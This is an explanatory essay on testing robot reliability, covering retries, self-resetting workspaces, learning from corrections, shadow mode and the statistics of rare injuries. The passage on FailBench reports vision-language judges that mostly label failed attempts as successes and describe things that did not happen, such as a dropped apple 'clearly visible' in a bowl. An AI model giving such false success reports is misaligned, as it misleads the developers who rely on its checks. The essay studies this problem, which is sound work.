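Suppose a robot picks up a cup in 90% of its attempts, and every failed attempt leaves the cup where it was. If the robot can retry up to three times, it fails only when all four attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that is 0.1⁴, so the robot succeeds 99.99% of the time.

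Now suppose that one attempt in a hundred breaks the cup. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success, a 9% chance of a harmless miss and a 1% chance of a breakage. The robot can retry only after a miss, so its chance of success with three retries is

0.90 × (1 + 0.09 + 0.09² + 0.09³) ≈ 0.989.

Further retries hardly help. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and a chance *b* of breakage, the success rate with unlimited retries is *p*/(*p* + *b*), which is again 98.9%. At that rate, a robot that moved 20 cups a day would break one every four or five days. Reducing breakages to one attempt in a thousand would raise the success rate to 99.9%.

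A robot that fails more often also breaks more cups, because it makes more attempts. If it succeeds in only half of its attempts and still breaks the cup in 1% of attempts, a robot allowed up to three retries per cup breaks about 1.8% of the cups it is asked to move.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong for tasks in which almost every failure is harmless, since a mediocre robot can do them reliably by retrying. Retrying can't undo a permanent failure such as breakage, so a robot that handles fragile things has to reduce its breakage rate in other ways.

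The 99.99% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes robot models that repeat the same action endlessly. If 5% of the cups in a house have a shape that the robot can never grip, its success rate cannot exceed 95%, however often it tries. Retries can also succeed more often than independent attempts would if the robot learns from the miss, as it did in the earlier example by looking at the blue cup from another side.

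Retries make some published success rates hard to compare. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) reports 99% success on difficult tasks with real robot arms, but it counts an attempt as successful if the robot finishes within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 40% per try would produce that result. The robots respond to each failure, so the true rate per try could be higher or lower. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery matters as much as precision in real use, which is reasonable if a failed try does no damage.

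### Robots that reset their own workspace

A robot practicing a task needs a suitable starting state for each attempt. It can try again right away after a missed grasp, but after it folds a shirt, somebody has to unfold the shirt and put it back in the basket. In autonomous reset, the robot returns its workspace to a starting state without human help.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, developed an early method that also tries to avoid situations from which the robot cannot return. The robot learns two policies, or ways of choosing actions. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns everything to the start. They work together as follows:

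1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. Before the robot carries it out, the program estimates the reset policy's chance of getting back to the start afterwards.
3. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the robot takes the action, and the forward policy proposes another.
4. If the estimate is too low, the robot does not take the action. The attempt ends early, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort, and the reset policy takes over.
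5. The reset policy also takes over when an attempt ends normally. If it repeatedly fails to return to the start, a person does a "hard reset" by hand.

The estimate is a learned version of the reachability measure described earlier. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more situations, so the forward policy may explore further.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method eventually performed as well as ordinary training while using half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as it did with ordinary training, and it ended up performing better because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

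All of these tests took place in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On a real robot, the estimate would be least reliable in situations the robot had not met before, which is also when it would matter most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several estimates. A cautious robot can abort if any one of them is too low, though it may then explore too little to learn the task. The method also assumes that the robot can return from at least one way of completing the task. Slicing a carrot does not meet this condition, because the cuts cannot be undone.

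*ENPIRE* brought automatic resets to real robots by having coding agents write the reset programs. People first supply a few minutes of example successes and failures and give feedback on the agents' programs, which reset the scene and check the result. The robots then practice without human help. If an arm leaves its permitted region, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets. To save time, the reset often returns the robot only to the start of the hardest step, such as the moment before it inserts a pin.

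One robot took more than an hour and a half to become nearly perfect at putting pins into 4 mm holes, while eight robots sharing their results took about 40 minutes. All three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into a target position in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials. Pins and blocks are convenient to practice with because they survive thousands of failures, whereas a robot learning to crack eggs would need a steady supply of eggs and someone to clean up after it.

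### Learning from failures and corrections

Levine's claim that robots learn from corrected mistakes has gained a good deal of support since the interview. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Physical Intelligence's results, describes a training method called Recap. The robot starts with a model trained on human demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

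A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Its predictions help identify which actions brought the robot closer to finishing than expected and which set it back. Recap trains the robot on all of its attempts, including the failures, with each action labeled good or bad. When the robot is deployed, it is instructed to choose good actions.

Four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, without any corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Box assembly took more practice, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. The robots finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but twice as many as they had originally after the second. On the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate. The final success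 rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

Practice can also correct a specific recurring mistake. Amin and colleagues laid out a shirt in a way that often led the earlier model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

Other systems have learned from far fewer failures. *Learning from Failure* (2026) uses models trained on videos of people to work out corrections for situations where a robot failed. With 20 new attempts per round, average success on five real tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two. A later method from Physical Intelligence focuses on a single difficult stage of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, and needs only hours or even minutes of practice.

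Robots can also pool their experience. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on the attempts of 16 two-armed robots, along with corrections from people. It averaged 95% success on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries, typically after a few hours of practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends shared learning to as many as 96 robots without experts showing them the right actions. When Physical Intelligence added data from paid laundry work by robots at Weave, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% per load and human interventions by 50%.

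Physical practice still takes more work and carries more risk than practice in software. Recap relies on people to reset the scene, label the results and step in. Their corrections vary in quality, so SiLRI, a method described in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), treats each correction as possibly mistaken. It reached 90% success in at most half the time an earlier method needed. *Physical AI* (2026) also points to equipment wear and safety risks, and concludes that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical in the physical world. Recap's robots mostly try small variations on behavior that already works fairly well.

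For safety-critical work, developers can let the robot fail on something less valuable first. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes a coding agent that revises the control program of a robotic endoscope, a flexible camera that doctors insert into the body. Physical tests revealed hazardous behavior in an insertion strategy that had looked good in recorded data. The agent then used failed trials to revise the program, and successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 in the first version to 17 of 21 in the fourth. A person had to authorize the physical trials, and the team tested the final version on six specimens of pig tissue. Levine's argument therefore partly applies to medical robots, since they can learn from mistakes before they reach a patient. But 17 of 21 would be far too low for unsupervised use on people, and a patient's body may differ from the specimens.

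### The cost of noticing a failure

A robot cannot correct a failure that nobody notices. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an attempt that passes the robot's own check even though the task has failed. To catch these failures, developers increasingly show a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

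*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes a judge recognizes and the share of failures it recognizes, so random guessing scores 50%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. No judge scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. The test did not include the current leading models, which may do better.

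Such errors add up over a long task. In the ten-step errand described earlier, the robot succeeded 82% of the time with a checker that was right 90% of the time. The success rate falls to about 58% if the checker is right 77% of the time, and to about 28% if it is right 60% of the time.

The errors also tend to be false reports of success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the better judges and found that it usually counted unclear cases as successes. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the judge described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, the judge concluded that a gripper was holding some grapes because it appeared to be from one camera, although two other cameras showed the grapes on the table. More reasoning did not seem to help, since the judge's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.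 Cropping the video to the part of the scene that showed whether the task had succeeded raised Gemini's score by just over two percentage points.

When the judge used to detect success is biased toward reporting it, the robot moves on when it should retry. If developers also use that judge to label training data, the robot learns to repeat the failure.

Other monitors detect failures during the attempt, so that the robot can stop before the error gets worse. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes one that uses signals from inside the robot's model. On a real task with a stove, it detected 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. On a task with two cups, it detected 8 of 14 failures but missed all four that happened at the first cup.

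Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show that a false alarm rate of one in eight can easily waste more than the alarms save. They consider a robot that stops at every alarm, resets the scene and starts again. If a reset uses 1 unit of resources, a typical successful attempt uses 0.1, and a failed attempt, which runs until its time limit, uses about 0.23. A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not it is caught early, so catching it early saves at most 0.23. A false alarm wastes a whole reset and requires a new attempt, which may itself fail, for a total of about 1.3.

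In one of the two main tests, about 137 of every 1,000 attempts failed. An ideal detector that recognized each of those failures at the start would save 137 × 0.23, or about 31 units. That saving would offset only 24 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 2.8%. Across both tests and different assumptions about the timing of false alarms, this break-even rate ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

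Real monitors did worse. One that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress caught 88% of failures, but on average only after 133 of the 220 steps allowed. This saved so little time that a false-alarm rate above 1.0% would cancel the benefit, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. None of the monitors clearly beat the policy of letting every attempt run until it succeeded or ran out of time. Using the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the extra time lost to false alarms to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. In some other tests, where failures were more common, one monitor saved a little time.

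The limit is so low partly because every failed attempt in these simulations simply ran out of time, and the calculation did not account for damage. If one failure in ten caused damage equivalent to 20 resets, and a timely alarm always prevented that damage, the same formula would allow a false-alarm rate of about 22%. A robot folding towels should therefore usually carry on when a monitor's signal is ambiguous, while one carrying wine glasses should stop on much weaker evidence, as long as the alarm comes before a glass falls.

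## Testing on real events without acting: shadow mode

Robots that learn from their mistakes need a place to make them, preferably away from customers. Software developers can let an agent fail in a staging environment, but according to premise 2, robots have no such copy of the world they work in.

A good staging environment runs the same code as the live system on the same kind of database, so a change that breaks staging would probably break the live system too. Failures in staging are harmless, and developers can repeat a test from the same starting state. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes moving an agent towards the live system in stages, starting with mock tools, simulators or read-only access.

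Simulators also let robots fail safely and repeat a test, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes their weaknesses with contact, soft objects and liquids. Developers can therefore trust a simulated test of carrying a box more than one of folding a wet towel or pushing a plug into a tight socket. Human behavior is even harder to simulate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that validating a realistic simulator of human drivers, including reckless ones, is harder than building a safe self-driving car.

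Shadow mode runs the new system on live real-world inputs and records what it would do, without letting it act, so the test doesn't require a copy.

### How shadow mode works

1. Live inputs, such as camera images, reach the new system while a person or an existing program is in control.
2. The new system chooses an action, and a program logs the choice along with the input and the time.
3. The person or existing program acts as usual. The new system's choice has no effect.
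4. Developers compare the two sets of actions and examine the disagreements to work out which choice was better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests and simulator stress tests, and before a limited release. It contrasts this passive method with A/B testing, in which the new system controls a share of the cases. Engineers can also use hardware to prevent the system from acting. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a university research car with a "ghost mode", in which the driving software runs while its connections to the car's controls are electronically cut.

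Shadow mode also reveals slow decisions, because the inputs are live. If a robot's model takes ten seconds to detect that a pan is boiling over, the log will show that the correct answer came too late. A simulator that pauses while the model runs would hide the delay.

### What Tesla has disclosed

*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first explicitly proposing shadow mode, as a way to select useful data from customers' cars. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) describes an early use. Tesla wanted cars to brake for obstacles that only their radar had detected. But on radar, a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign may seem to be in the car's path. So at first, the cars would only note when they would have braked and compare that with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla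 would add it to a list of harmless objects. Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently, and later at full strength when a collision was about 99.99% certain.

Shadow mode is well suited to detecting unnecessary braking because the log records what happened when the driver did not brake. If the driver passed safely under a sign without braking, braking was unnecessary. The log is less informative about the benefits of braking, since it cannot show whether braking would have prevented a crash or led to a collision with the car behind.

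In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a more ambitious use. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that new cars would record when the self-driving system might have avoided or caused accidents. Musk hoped to show regulators a statistically significant safety benefit before the system was allowed to act.

Tesla has said more about the scale of this program than about its results. In a letter to California's vehicle regulator covering 2017, the company said that hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars tested features in shadow mode and that it could draw on billions of miles of driving. Automotive Testing Technology International quoted the letter, but the quoted passages do not include the number of accidents the software would have avoided or caused.

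*Article 39*, Tesla's online summary of its later case for European approval, lists eight studies of the company's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), but describes none of them as a shadow-mode study. The main ones cover cars that the system was driving while a person supervised. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent in these cars, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, any of which may affect when drivers switch the system on. The collision rates also reflect the drivers' interventions, so they measure the safety of the system and its supervisor together.

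### What the log leaves out

Suppose a driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, while new software runs in shadow mode. The software has a fault that would always point the car half a degree left of the driver's course. If the software were in control and never corrected itself, the car would drift about 17 cm to the left each second. It would reach the lane marking, 90 cm away, after about five seconds.

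In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car centered, so the log contains only a series of half-degree differences between the software's steering and the driver's. If the software had been in control, it might have corrected the resulting drift, or it might have steered further left. The log can't show which, because the car was never off-center during the test.

Once the software's proposed action differs from the one actually taken, the log no longer shows what would have happened if the software had acted, including how other people would have reacted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a Waymo car that starts to slow down for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The human operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind has no need to brake. If engineers replay the recording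 with the Waymo car continuing to slow down, the car behind may appear to drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

Here the software was driving and a person took over, the reverse of shadow mode, but the same information is missing. Waymo estimates it by simulating the few seconds after a takeover. Its engineers first calculate what the software would have done. If the car's simulated path overlaps with somebody's recorded path, they replace that person's recorded behavior with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision.

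Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles of driving with operators in the Phoenix area. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The data, which also covered 65,000 driverless miles, contained 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, so a count of actual collisions would have missed those five. However, Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The simulated contacts depend on Waymo's models of people, which gave a single response to each situation even though real drivers' reaction times vary.

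### Open-loop and closed-loop errors

Shadow mode is an open-loop test, meaning the system's choices do not affect what it encounters next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that closed-loop testing, where those choices do have an effect, is closer to real driving, because each scene on the road depends partly on the driver's earlier actions and errors. But the paper also notes that closed-loop testing is limited to simulation for safety reasons.

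The two kinds of test can give very different error counts. A robot might have a 0.1% chance of choosing a wrong movement at each step of a 100-step task and, after making one wrong movement, get every later one wrong too. In an open-loop test, it would average 0.1 wrong movements per task, because someone else's correct action follows each mistake. When the robot acts for itself, the average would be about 4.9. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that errors from imitation can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps. A robot that recovers well does much better, but an open-loop test can't show whether it recovers.

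Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for self-driving systems. One common open-loop measure is the distance between a system's planned path and the path an expert driver took. Across seven systems, this distance had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance in a simulator. UniAD, the system closest to the expert's path, had the second-worst driving score. They also cite an earlier study in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

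A better open-loop measure gives more useful results. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a planned four-second path for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress along the route, while other road users keep to their recorded movements. Its ranking of eight systems closely matched the closed-loop ranking, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). But SafeDrive, which had the best collision-avoidance score, ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, since the closed-loop test penalizes cars for going too slowly. Its lower rank may reflect the scoring more than any danger, and eight systems are too few to show how well the measure works in general.

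Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. Closed-loop failures fell steadily as the company used more computing power for training, following the same type of curve as open-loop errors. The paper suggests that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues point out that this relationship holds within one family of designs but not between different designs. If so, shadow mode may be more useful to a company comparing successive versions of its own model than to a regulator comparing rival products.

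Open-loop tests are more reliable for perception than for planning, because whether a pedestrian is standing at the curb does not depend on what the software would have done next. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) finds that developers can verify a car's sensing largely on recorded data, but need closed-loop tests to check how accurately the car follows a commanded acceleration. Mobileye also validates perception offline, separately from driving decisions. Its 2017 paper argues that validating planning with driving data is impractical, because every software change would require collecting as much new data as before. The paper uses this argument to support the formal safety rules it proposes.

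### What statistics can recover

Sometimes the log includes actions that the new system would also have taken. Off-policy estimation uses them to predict how well the new system would perform, even though a different policy collected the data.

Suppose an old robot program grasps cups from the side 90% of the time and from above 10% of the time, choosing at random. A new program would always grasp from above. Of 1,000 logged grasps, 100 were from above, and 80 of those succeeded. The new program's estimated success rate is therefore 80%, even though it has never moved the arm.

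For a task with several steps, the standard formula is

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of logged attempts and *R*ᵢ is the result of attempt *i*, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that the new policy would have chosen all the actions in that attempt, divided by the probability that the old one would. In the cup example, each grasp from above has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each grasp from the side has a weight of 0, which gives (10 × 80)/1,000 = 0.8.

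The resulting estimate is less certain because the 1,000 logged grasps provide no more precision than 100 direct trials would. Its margin of error is at least about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 direct trials. Precision falls quickly as tasks get longer. If the old policy has a 90% chance of choosing the new policy's action at each of 100 steps, only about one logged attempt in 38,000 will match from start to finish. The estimate then depends on a handful of attempts with very large weights. Developers can reduce this variance by adding a model that predicts the missing outcomes, but errors in the model can bias the result.

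The method also fails if the old policy never takes the action in question. Human drivers almost never steer towards a pedestrian, so their logs contain almost no data on what happens when a car does. Developers also have to estimate how likely a human driver is to choose each action, because nobody knows the exact probabilities.

### Who acts while a robot is in shadow mode?

A car usually has a human driver who performs the same task with the same controls as the software. Tesla's customers were going to drive anyway, so each trip could supply a comparison between the driver's actions and the software's choices without extra work. In most homes, nobody operates a robot's arms to load the dishwasher, so there are no matching human actions to compare with the robot's choices.

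Remote operation comes closest to the situation in a car. *Teleopit* (2026) describes a system that lets a person control a humanoid robot as it tidies a table, opens doors and sorts items on a shelf. A policy trained on recordings of this work can later replace the operator, sending the same type of movement commands to an otherwise unchanged control system. In principle, the policy could first log its commands without sending them while the operator worked, but in the published experiments it took control. A company would also have to pay an operator for every hour of such testing.

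Comparing movements is also a problem because open-loop measures often penalize valid alternatives, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. If the operator picks up a mug by its handle and the policy would have held it around the middle, the two disagree, but both grasps may work. Developers would have to examine many harmless disagreements to find the dangerous ones.

A second option is to let an older policy control the robot while a new one runs in the background. They share a body, so their commands can be compared directly. But the new policy encounters only situations the old one gets into. If the old policy never handles wine glasses, the log cannot show what the new one would do after picking one up. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a release process that compares a new robot policy with the one it came from, using trials in which the new policy acts, and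 requires a person to confirm its deployment. For high-risk tasks, *Physical AI* recommends starting in simulation, in restricted workspaces or in setups that connect real hardware to a simulated environment.

A robot could spend its first weeks in a home only watching. Developers could check whether it recognizes glass, detects a toddler approaching, or correctly predicts which cupboard the bowls go in. It could also log when it would have turned off the burner under an egg, allowing for its own delay, and compare that with when the cook did. But it would learn little about how heavy or slippery things are, and it would not get the views its wrist camera captures when it reaches for something. The family would also have to accept a camera in the kitchen while the robot did no useful work.

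Documented examples from 2025 and 2026 are few. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses the term "shadow mode" for a robot that handles objects. The method feeds a trained policy the observations recorded during demonstrations, calculates the effort and energy of the movements it proposes, and compares them with those of the demonstrations. The result is used to set one number in the robot's controller. As a check, the policy also controlled the robot in five episodes per task, which produced nearly the same number and an equal success rate. Using recordings worked well in this case, but the purpose was to tune a controller, and true shadow mode would use live inputs. The tests also used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, so they do not show that shadow mode can establish whether a household robot is safe.

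### When software lacks a copy too

The closest software equivalent of shadow mode is a dry run, in which an agent lists the changes it would make without making them. A coding agent's developers can usually also make the changes in a copy of the program, run it and see what happens, which makes the test closed-loop. This is an advantage over testing a robot in shadow mode, which doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had acted.

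The advantage disappears when the next step depends on somebody outside the system. If a software agent has to negotiate a refund with a supplier, a dry run can show its first email, but the supplier never receives it and so never replies. Developers can have another model play the supplier, but then the test depends on how realistic that model is, just as Waymo's simulations depend on its models of drivers. Testing a trading program with imaginary money has a similar problem, because imaginary orders do not move the market. To find out how people respond, a company eventually has to let the agent deal with some of them.

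Premise 2 is therefore largely correct for tasks that involve complicated contact, soft materials or liquids, because robot developers have no test environment as faithful as a software sandbox. The contrast with software is weaker when the uncertainty comes from other people, since a staging environment does not contain them either. Shadow mode gives robots realistic inputs without the risk of acting and can expose perception errors, slow decisions and some bad plans. It cannot show whether a robot would recover from its own mistakes, so developers still have to let the robot act, at first where a mistake would do little damage.

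## How much evidence shows that serious failures are rare

Each hour that an autonomous robot operates without anyone getting hurt is a little evidence that it is safe. The argument that robots need more testing than software agents doesn't establish how much more. For rare and serious failures, fairly simple statistics give a minimum amount of testing, which is far more than any laboratory can do.

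### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same small probability *p* of injuring someone in every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without an injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest injury rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, a developer can rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. The rule also works for time, so *T* hours without an injury give an upper bound of about 3/*T* injuries per hour.

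A robot with an injury rate above the bound would have injured somebody in at least 95% of such tests. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be much lower.

### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Its formula is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of miles the cars must drive without a failure, *C* is the confidence level, and *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

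The required distance depends on the confidence level. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, and using that level here would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. Requiring 99% would raise it to about 420 million.

These distances are minimums, because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. The uncertainty in a count of *x* events is roughly 1.96/√*x* of the count, so the fleet would have to cause about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars, and safer cars would have to drive even farther to reach the same count. If the cars actually caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than people do, showing that they were safer would take about 5 billion miles.

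Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under the rule of three, only about 4 million miles without an injury are needed to show a rate no higher than that.

A December 2025 post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the calculation but challenges the assumption that the fleet would have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good objection to the claim that the evidence can never be gathered. But a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released its product, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what it could show before release.

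### Rates too low to test

Software engineers had faced the same problem long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, which are designed to have about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand copies of the system, running day and night, would take about 34 years to accumulate that many hours.

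Developers can test a robot's model and its safety monitor separately and multiply their failure rates, but the result is reliable only if the monitor misses the model's actual errors no more often than it misses those in its tests. Suppose the model makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous movement in 1,000. If every missed movement injures someone, the robot causes one injury per 10 million hours. Developers could check the model's rate in about 30,000 hours and the monitor's in about 3,000 trials, which is far less testing than measuring the injury rate directly.

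Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the parts fail independently. If 1% of the dangerous movements happen because glare has blinded a camera that the monitor also uses, those movements alone cause an injury every million hours, ten times the calculated rate. Butler and Finelli identified this assumption as the weak point of redundant software. In experiments, programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

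*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what a failure-free record implies about future reliability. If someone knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and initially considered every failure rate equally likely, the probability they should assign to another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000. If a company launches after a failure-free trial and increases its fleet's use tenfold, the chance of an equally long period without a failure is only 1 in 11.

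### Thirty million hours of housework

Suppose a company wants to show that its home robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 10 million hours of use. That target is strict compared with American driving, which causes a death about every 3.7 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. But it isn't unreasonably strict, because a million robots that barely met it, each working four hours a day, would still seriously injure about 146 people a year.

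Under the rule of three, a company needs 30 million injury-free hours to show that its robots rarely injure people. Ten thousand robots used four hours a day accumulate 14.6 million hours a year, so they would need about two years. A laboratory running ten robots day and night would need more than 300 years. If someone is injured, the company can still show that injuries are rare, but it needs more hours.

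| Serious injuries during the test | Hours needed | Time for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 47 million | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 63 million | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 78 million | 5.3 years |

A safe robot can also fail the test by chance. One that is twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of finishing 30 million hours without a serious injury, and even one that is ten times as safe has a 26% chance of causing one in that time. A company that plans for only the minimum number of hours is relying on its robot being far safer than the target.

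### What success rates measure

Robot companies usually publish success rates, which don't measure how often serious failures happen. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the source of the 99.1% laundry figure, counts an attempt as successful if the robot folds the garment and stacks it without help. Of 785 attempts in homes new to the robot, 778 succeeded. Graders then took off a star for faults such as edges more than two inches out of line. The scoring doesn't consider harm, so a robot that bumped into a toddler would still get full marks if it went on to fold and stack the shirt properly.

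Those 778 folds took about 30 hours in total. Even if nobody was hurt, 30 hours is only enough to rule out injury rates above one every ten hours. The target of one injury per 10 million hours is a million times lower. Dyna, another robotics company, reported that a pair of robot arms folded more than 700 napkins over 24 hours at over 99.4% accuracy and without human help, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That day of folding is no stronger as evidence about injuries than Sunday's 30 hours.

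The figures are good evidence of how well the robot folds. Sunday fixed its grading rules in advance, and a second annotator checked every grade. Still, some of the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The robot folded all 98 pairs of shorts and all 7 sleeveless tops. After 98 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rule of three is too rough for 7 trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 35%, so a robot that fails on a third of sleeveless tops could still have folded all 7.

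Owners also care whether a robot can fold a whole basket without a failure. If it succeeds on 99.1% of garments and failures are independent, it will do so for a basket of 30 about 76% of the time. That is acceptable for folding, because somebody can refold a shirt.

Academic tests are usually much smaller. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that many published results on real robots come from only a few trials per task, and that outcomes vary depending on who sets up each trial. It concludes that current evidence does not support claims that robots are reliable, even at completing tasks. If nobody gets hurt in twenty trials, the injury rate could still be 14% per trial.

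### Which hours count

The rule of three assumes that every hour carries the same risk, but the risk in homes varies. If a company collects 30 million hours without a serious injury but only 2% of them are in homes with toddlers, it has 600,000 hours of evidence about toddlers. The bound for those homes is one serious injury per 200,000 hours, which is 50 times weaker than the bound from all 30 million hours. If the family is out for three of the four hours that the robot works each day, most of the hours provide little evidence about injuries to anyone.

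Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, quotes a manager at a data company who says homes are difficult because of children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. The company sells data for such cases, so it has an interest in the claim, but robot tests do show that results can carry over poorly to new settings. When Sunday trained a version of its model without the usual broad pretraining, the robot folded 96% of garments in familiar settings and 14% in new ones. With full pretraining, it folded 100% in both. Each of these figures came from 50 attempts, so the robot could still fail 6% of the time in new settings, and nobody knows whether safety carries over as well as folding does.

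Software updates weaken this evidence because the hours were collected on a version that the robots no longer run. If the company with 10,000 robots updates them every month, each version collects about 1.2 million hours. On its own, a month without a serious injury supports an upper bound of only one per 400,000 hours. To use the full 30 million hours, the company has to assume that none of the updates made the robots more dangerous, which is what the test is meant to establish.

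Hours logged before an update still count if the update only corrected a spelling mistake on the robot's display, but a new foundation model may change every decision the robot makes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that edits to a language model can introduce errors and biases while barely changing its general test scores, and recommends repeating safety tests on acting robots after each model update. The old hours probably remain good evidence about whatever stayed the same, such as the motors, the brakes and the weight of the arm. For what changed, the company needs another reason to believe the new version is no worse.

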